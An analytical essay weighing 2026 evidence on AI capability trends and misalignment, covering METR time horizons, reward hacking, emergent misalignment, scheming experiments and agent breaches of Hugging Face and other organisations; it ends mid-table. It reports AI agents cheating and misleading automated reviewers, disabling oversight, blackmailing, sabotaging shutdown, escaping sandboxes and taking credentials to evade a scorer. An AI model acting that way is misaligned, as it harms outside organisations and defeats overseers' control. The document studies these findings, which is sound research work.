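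METR has since moved towards harder, messier tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks. One was a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

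The November update includes tasks much longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential growth in some abilities, with models still weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

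One likely reason for the difference is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, since nobody may know for months whether it was good. METR's original tasks all have answers that a computer can check, so the time horizon is based on the kind of work where progress should be fastest.

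### From test tasks to real work

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Until recently, anyone extrapolating from it had to assume that success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published data that partly test this assumption.

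OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

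In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

These gaps are large, but exponential growth would close them fairly quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons on real work double every four months. Naam's more serious argument is that horizons on real work are not doubling that fast. By his account, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

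OpenAI's own figures suggest that the growth rate is so hard to agree on because it depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. The estimates here treat each band as a single task length in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's kind of curve through the two success rates. On that basis, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, a 2.6-fold increase in seven months, or a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to about 16.

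Two points are very weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% crossings lie far outside the two bands, although the October one is close to Naam's figure. If the pattern is real, agents have become much better at sometimes finishing a long job but only slightly better at reliably finishing a short one. The 50% horizon would then show rapid progress and the 80% horizon very little.

OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks staff give to agents. The Russian technology site iXBT points out in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff began to delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to avoid.

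Results outside AI companies look weaker still. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Freelance clients want a finished product with no faulty or missing parts, a standard closer to an 80% or 99% success rate than to 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

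### Whether progress is speeding up

In November, METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic after its researchers spent 11 weeks there with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main finding was that, as of October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but said this number was also very uncertain.

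Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR can treat the acceleration as a measurement, but everyone else has to rely largely on METR's well-informed account. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who built the compute model behind Carlsmith's feasibility premise and now works at METR, is among the most alarmed by the findings, but she agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

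In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because the employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that it doesn't come from faster growth in computing power. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Naam also points out that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, which can look like acceleration even if the frontier is moving at a steady pace. The estimate also depends on which models are included. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest internal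 models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

Data from OpenAI suggest a smaller change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points is one every 3.7 months. Both are close to the four months often quoted for METR's trend, but they don't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from the models METR measured.

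OpenAI's recently published perplexity figures show a different pattern of progress from time horizons. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and these figures are from before any later training for particular skills. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, suspects that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement. If it is real, OpenAI's models barely improved on perplexity while their time horizon rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

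In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) offers a general explanation for such conflicts. He argues that no measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does. An extra point on a benchmark, or an extra doubling of task length, may be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. He seems right, which means that whether progress is exponential depends on the scale chosen. The time horizon is still useful, because estimating the risk requires knowing when AI systems will be able to do certain things, and hours of human work are at least a scale that people understand.

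### Cotra's comparison with the brain

Before time horizons existed, the best-known attempt to quantify the feasibility premise was Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system that would transform the world, and when somebody could afford that much. Her median estimate for the date was around 2050.

The part about affordability used observable trends, such as the falling price of computation and companies' growing spending on training. The computing requirement came from an argument that a machine able to do what a brain does might need about as much computing power as a brain. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a maximum firing rate of some hundreds of times a second, which limits it to roughly 10^17 signals a second. But nobody knows how many computer operations one signal is equivalent to, or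 how much training such a machine would need. Cotra considered several possibilities for the amount of training, from what a person learns in one lifetime to everything that happened over the course of evolution, and these differ by more than ten orders of magnitude.

Measuring the trends better could do little to resolve this. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. At that rate, covering ten orders of magnitude takes about 15 years. If the true factor were three, it would take 21. The choice between a lifetime and evolution could therefore move the date by 15 years or more, while an error of that size in the measured trend would move it by about six.

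Time horizons improve on this method because they measure what models can do and don't depend on a theory of the brain. They still require a linking assumption about how long a task a system would have to complete before it became dangerous, and nobody has measured that length either.

### Carlsmith's first two premises in 2026

Carlsmith's feasibility premise requires a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. A time horizon instead compares a model with contractors who have some experience but no background in the project, so even a horizon of several months wouldn't show that the model outperforms the best humans at anything.

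The evidence on research is striking but uneven. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which had gone unsolved for over 160 years. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the report is correct, the result would come close to meeting Carlsmith's condition in mathematics, depending on how much of the work was Alpoge's. But mathematics is the clearest example of a field with checkable answers, and progress there may be weak evidence about fields without them. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

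The evidence on hacking includes the exploits that GPT-5.6 Sol used to uncover hidden tests and, more seriously, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both are observed cases of AI systems doing harmful things that take skill, but neither compares the systems with the best human hackers. METR's tasks don't cover persuasion or political and military strategy, and an AI system would probably need those skills to keep power over people.

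How reliable a system must be depends on the task, and the 50% horizon doesn't capture this. Someone looking for a weakness in a computer network can often try many times, so a 50% success rate is enough. A system carrying out a secret plan might have to avoid every mistake that would expose it. If such a plan had 100 steps and the system got each one right 99% of the time, it would complete the plan 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete the plan 0.6% of the time.

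The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. People still connect the two. According to Mother Jones, Cotra expects that if AI systems speed up AI research in a continuing loop, the resulting systems would be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Observation supports the first step of this argument, since METR has found signs that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The claim that the loop will continue is an extrapolation, and METR isn't confident that there will be no bottlenecks in the next 12 months. The claim that the resulting systems would win a conflict is argued, not measured, and it depends as much on how people respond as on what the systems can do.

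Observations support Carlsmith's incentives premise more strongly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people.

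The respondents work for a company that sells AI, and the trades they were asked about were hypothetical, so they gave nothing up by answering. The spending is stronger evidence than their answers. The spending also weakens one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubt, that companies might meet their needs with narrow systems that don't plan. In AI research, at least, people use the same general agents for many kinds of work, from answering questions to running experiments, and much of that work involves planning.

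So far, though, people mostly supervise the agents. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Such mistakes give companies a reason to keep people involved, which would weaken as the agents became more reliable. Whether companies would deploy systems that are also strategically aware and leave them unsupervised is still a matter of inference. A higher credence for the first two premises seems justified, but even certainty about both wouldn't quite double Carlsmith's total.

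### Forecasts that people can score

Forecasters can soon check their predictions of a measured input. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she put 60% probability on a value between 15 and 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so reaching her median required a little over two doublings in the year. By 5 March, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours, more than one doubling, for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

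This feedback is useful, and Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment will never receive anything like it in time. It also came just before time horizons grew too long for METR to measure reliably. METR now considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and nearly all of Cotra's range lies above that. The old task suite can show that her forecast was too low, but not whether the true horizon is 30 hours or 300.

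Forecasts of the 80% horizon have remained possible to score for somewhat longer. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, well within the range of the tasks, so a prediction for the end of 2026 could be scored within months. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 16 hours in eight months, and forecasters would then need METR's longer tasks to score the 80% horizon too.

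## Experiments on misalignment and power-seeking

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, but Carlsmith's premises about alignment difficulty (40%) and damaging failures (65%) concern what such systems would do, and he supported both mainly by argument. Researchers have since tested many models for misbehaviour and found many examples. It is less clear how much these results should change either estimate, because most of the experiments involve unusual training or invented situations, while the premises are about future systems that people have chosen to deploy.

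### Hadshar's three grades

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) is the most direct attempt to grade this evidence. Rose Hadshar, of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed the literature, built a database of observed cases and interviewed six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI. She interviewed no sceptics, partly because she lacked the resources for a representative sample, but most of the six still called the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative or uncertain.

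Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not as intended, as when the boat-race program circled to hit the same blocks. Hadshar graded the experimental evidence for it as strong. Most clear cases came from toy environments, but some came from systems in use. A healthcare screening system from 2019 used predicted costs to estimate how ill patients were. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. No known case was catastrophic. To cause a catastrophe, a badly specified goal would have to seem good enough for someone to deploy the system where the stakes are high, and then lead to results extremely different from what they wanted.

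Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that fits its training but later diverges from the intended goal. Hadshar graded the evidence as weak. In one experiment, an agent trained on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. All the cases she found were demonstrations, and nobody could establish that the systems had learned goals rather than habits. A wrong goal also often makes a system perform badly. For example, a program that learns to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of cancer will misdiagnose new patients, so a hospital is unlikely to keep it.

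Hadshar found that the conceptual arguments for power-seeking were strong but the observational evidence was weak. Language models had produced answers that expressed a willingness to acquire resources, but they may only have been imitating their training data. She knew of no convincing real-world example, though whether one exists has become an open question since the incidents of 2026.

Several interviewees said that observed cases were only a small part of why they were concerned. Victoria Krakovna, who compiled a well-known list of specification-gaming cases, gave examples more weight. She attributed about 40% of her concern to them and 60% to conceptual arguments, but said these numbers were partly made up. A common explanation for the weak evidence was that current systems don't pursue goals consistently enough to seek power. This is reasonable, but it makes the concern hard to test.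 Anyone who accepts it should say in advance what level of capability systems would have to reach before a continued lack of power-seeking counted as evidence against the concern.

### Cheating by capable models

The evidence for specification gaming has become stronger since 2023 and now includes frontier models doing real work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would make other models behave better. The agents competed on a leaderboard under explicit rules, such as a ban on using test data, and nobody asked them to cheat. An automated monitor later checked all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%.

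In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. More worryingly, in eight, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the count would leave out any cheating that this model tends not to detect.

Cheating can be far more common when the situation encourages it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to tamper with the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Models were especially likely to cheat when the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play. The researchers also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, though these may just have been bad moves.

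More training doesn't necessarily remove reward hacking, which is specification gaming that exploits a flaw in the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to correct it in language-model agents. The paper describes reward hacking as a structural consequence of having capable models optimise a stand-in for the real goal. That may be right, but the study revisits a set of simple grid environments built for safety research, and its results can't show that every kind of training would fail.

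So the grade for specification gaming was right, but Hadshar's doubt about its severity remains, because resubmitting a method to get a better score by chance is far less severe than causing a trillion dollars of damage.

### Emergent misalignment

Cheating would be more dangerous if a model that learned one bad habit picked up others. Researchers call a broad version of this effect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on a small dataset of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some in which it advocated eradicating humans.

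This resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the examples fit both a narrow lesson about code and a broad one about being harmful, and the model partly learned the broad one. But Betley's team chose bad examples on purpose, whereas goal misgeneralisation is worrying mainly because it could result from training that looks good.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether learning to cheat makes a model misaligned in other ways. Two 2025 studies induced this emergent misalignment through reward hacking, one on harmless tasks and one in a company's production training. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, the same as without that training. But a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became stronger,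 which they consider a possible early warning.

Misalignment rates depend on how the answers are scored. Most studies ask another language model, the judge, to score each answer from 0 to 100 and count answers below a threshold as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and threshold rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

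They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on odd but harmless material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5% after training on scatological answers. A rate of 5% in another experiment may therefore reflect unusual training in general rather than anything sinister in the data. That would also mean that training on harmless material can make a model less safe.

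Apparent fixes for misalignment can be fragile too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then good advice, then risky advice again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, and most of the quick recovery disappeared.

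Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, offer the best-controlled comparison so far. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 questions and scenarios. For nearly every dataset they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. Their score for each behaviour is

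Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. If a model already deceives in 60% of answers, a score of 0.425 means the rate rises to 77%. Averaged over all the behaviours and datasets, scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8's score may be low because the training method had little effect on its unusual architecture.

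Domingues and colleagues also found that a single overall rate can hide changes in particular behaviours. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% on the eight questions that most studies use, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. For estimates like Carlsmith's, the most important omission is that power-seeking is not among the eight behaviours. The experiments show that training can change a model's conduct far outside the subject of the training data, which makes goal misgeneralisation more plausible than it looked in 2023, but they don't show that the resulting models seek power.

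### The power-seeking theorems

The conceptual case that AI systems would seek power includes mathematical proofs. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a standard model of decision-making, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open.

Imagine an agent at a fork. One path leads to a single end state, in which people switch the agent off. The other path keeps it running and lets it choose any of n further end states. Each of the n + 1 end states gets a reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each one is then equally likely to have the highest reward, with probability 1/(n + 1). An agent that maximises its reward stays running whenever the best end state is among the n, so

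P(stays running) = n / (n + 1)

The probability that the agent avoids being switched off is 75% with three further end states and rises to 99% with 99 of them. It avoids being switched off because most of the things it might want require it to keep running, and the calculation does not assume a desire to survive.

Philosophers including David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow have questioned how much such theorems show about real AI systems. A central objection is that training doesn't draw goals at random, because developers reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour.

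To see how much this matters in the example, suppose all rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training might raise the reward for being switched off to 0.99 and leave the others random. Or it might teach the agent a general aversion to ignoring shutdown requests, which subtracts 1 from the reward for every end state on the other path.

| Further end states | Stays running: all rewards random | Stays running: switching off worth 0.99 | Stays running: general aversion |
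|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 9% | 0% |
| 99 | 99% | 63% | 0% |
| 999 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0% |

Making one outcome very attractive works only when the agent has few alternatives, because if it has many, one of them will probably be better still. A general aversion works however many alternatives there are. We therefore can't infer much about a trained system from the theorem until we know whether training is more like the first or the second.

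Later theorems address part of the objection. As Hadshar summarises them, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that don't choose optimally, and Krakovna and János Kramár extended it to agents that learn a goal. Defenders can also say that training removes only the goals that would have caused visible bad behaviour during training, and that the counting argument can be applied again to the many that remain. But the argument still needs an assumption about how likely each remaining goal is, and a critic can reasonably doubt that training leaves them all about equally likely.

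Keeping options open also falls far short of taking power from people. An agent can stay running without acquiring anything, so concluding from the theorem that AI would disempower people requires a further argument about which options the agent could gain at human expense.

### Training models to behave better

Researchers can test whether training produces a general change, at least for behaviour they know how to measure. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. The power-seeking tests checked whether Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, would take covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it didn't need. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

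For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case to longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the failure. Training generalised only when it used several tests that framed the same failure in different ways. These results look more like the general aversion in the example than an adjustment to one outcome.

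Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

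In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. The experiment is a small test of the hope that each trusted model can help people supervise its successor. The two models were two points apart on Epoch's capabilities index, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year, so the result provides little evidence about the widening gap that worries Hubinger.

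If these improvements would last in deployed systems, they are a reason to go below 40% for alignment difficulty. Chen and colleagues say their tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research has no benchmark to settle whether it worked. Automated researchers could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

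A method could improve test scores by removing the tendency to seek power or by removing only the signs of it, which complicates any update to Carlsmith's premises. The first makes alignment easier, but the second makes a dangerous system more attractive to deploy, and so makes damaging failures more likely.

### Tests for scheming

Other researchers look for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In one widely cited test, they gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them that nothing else mattered. The models then learned that their developers wanted something else and that they could disable an oversight mechanism. Some models disabled it. In another test, a model acting as a company's assistant found evidence of an employee's affair and used it for blackmail.

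Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimp's sessions in full and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that people who study scheming, like the ape researchers, rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerate their results.

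In a well-known story from GPT-4's testing, the model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get them to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, since the model couldn't.

The criticism about control conditions is probably the most useful for future experiments. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to let people shut it down will sometimes follow one instruction and sometimes the other. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a trivial conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If the model's choices vary just as much in the dessert case, the shutdown result may show only that it handles contradictions inconsistently. In the blackmail study, the researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that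 the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

Gupta and colleagues cite a follow-up to an experiment in which some models sabotaged their own shutdown even when instructed to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the incentive to complete the task. The ambiguity weakens the original claim, but the incentive is a less convincing way to explain the result away, because it is the motive that instrumental convergence predicts.

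Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray people on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. The comparison is a fair warning against reading beliefs and desires into a model's answers, but it is less reassuring about agents with real tools, because a model that plays a blackmailer with access to a real email account is blackmailing someone. The contrived tests don't measure how often such a role would come up. They show that a model can behave this way, but are much weaker evidence of its propensity, or how readily it would do so unprompted.

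Gupta and colleagues accept that a demonstration of bad behaviour can justify monitoring, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and they note that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation before, including of tobacco. But they object to describing such a demonstration as if it established what the model intends.

### From a test rate to Carlsmith's premises

On Gupta and colleagues' account, a behavioural test supports a claim of the form: in this setting, by this method of scoring, the behaviour occurs at this rate. Predicting how often it will occur in use requires something else:

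P(behaviour in use) = sum over situations of P(situation) × P(behaviour in that situation)

Experimenters choose a situation and measure how often the model misbehaves in it, but they don't measure how often such situations arise in real use. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 80% of runs of a contrived test, and people use it a billion times a year. If one use in ten million creates a comparable situation, there will be 80 cases of blackmail a year. If one in 10,000 does, there will be 80,000.

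A test that finds no failures has a similar limit. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion uses in the same situation would produce about three million failures.

Carlsmith's premises also concern systems more capable than any that researchers have tested, and the evidence about how misbehaviour changes with capability is mixed. Hadshar cites a study in which more capable agents with badly specified goals diverged further from what their designers wanted, sometimes suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests fits this finding. But the two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' comparison were the least susceptible to emergent misalignment, though age didn't predict susceptibility among the rest.

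Better models may also be better at recognising tests. In work that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models could often identify transcripts that came from evaluations. This doesn't prove that a model can detect when it is being evaluated itself, but if future models can, and behave better as a result, a low failure rate will be weaker evidence of safe behaviour than it is now.

The experiments can still change a credence without measuring it. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the results would be if alignment were difficult than if it were easy. Suppose someone starts from Carlsmith's 40% and thinks the observed cheating is twice as likely if alignment is difficult. The odds go from 2:3 to 4:3, which raises the probability that alignment is difficult to 57% and the total from 5.1% to 7.3%. If the same person thinks Chen and colleagues' improvements are twice as likely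 if alignment is easy, the probability returns to 40%. Someone else could read the same papers and decide that the cheating is ten times as likely if alignment is difficult and that the improvements are equally likely either way. Nobody can measure the right ratios, because nobody has a set of past alignment problems, some difficult and some easy, to measure them from.

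## The agent incidents of 2026 and the human response

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations, although nobody had set out to test whether they would. These incidents are the first field data on whether AI systems would do harmful things nobody intended and whether people would stop them, two factors that Carlsmith could only argue about.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It put the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and turned off some usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. Some agents got out. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrative access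 across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after gaining a first foothold.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

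Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be done this way. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for details of the scorer, which they hoped Hugging Face might have. METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer, not stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

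METR's figures also show roughly how common the behaviour was. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, at most 6% used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been active on it for some hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. So the behaviour was rare overall but almost universal among agents in certain conditions, which usually included an impossible task and always a way to reach other agents. A developer who tested single agents on solvable tasks might have seen none of it.

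Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's models hacked four services that the company hasn't named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that two Claude models and an internal one had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

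The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These counts include only what companies found and reported, so they give a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

### Whether the agents sought power

Carlsmith worries about systems that acquire resources, access or influence their designers never meant them to have. The agents did this when they collected other people's credentials, reached the internet and took administrator rights on machines belonging to two companies. Nobody had told them to acquire access. They did it for roughly the reason Carlsmith gives, which is that access helps with almost any task, including cheating on a test. This is probably better evidence for instrumental convergence than any of the laboratory results,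 because no experimenter had set up the situation to make acquiring access tempting.

METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. METR didn't check the labels closely. If they are about right, most of these agents sought access partly as a general resource. That is closer to what Carlsmith describes than a search for one clue would be.

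Other details fit his picture less well. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using credentials it had no right to. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher asking for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering.

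Many agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task or crash their environment, so that others would learn something. Some believed they were already disqualified and had little to lose. This behavior differs from what instrumental convergence suggests, which is that a planner will try to stay running. A group whose members will sacrifice themselves for it may still be harder to stop than a single agent that protects itself.

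The agents' behaviour began in May, during training on ordinary work, so OpenAI's request that they hack doesn't fully explain it. An agent that had to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files, so it attacked an internal server to try to reach the internet. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argues that the hacking benchmark was a significant cause, because it prompts agents to think about hacking and then gives many of them tasks they can't do. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

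A better objection is that the system was tested without the guardrails on OpenAI's released products, which OpenAI argues would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Carlsmith's premise about damaging failures concerns deployed systems, so a failure in testing supports it only if we assume that something similar could happen after release.

The damage was also far below his threshold of $1 trillion. To reach it, a hundred organisations would each have had to lose $10 billion, far more than anything the companies have described. The incidents make unintended power-seeking look more likely, but they provide little evidence about whether it would ever cause that much damage.

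### How long people took to respond

| Incident | Began | Company noticed | Public learned | Main action |
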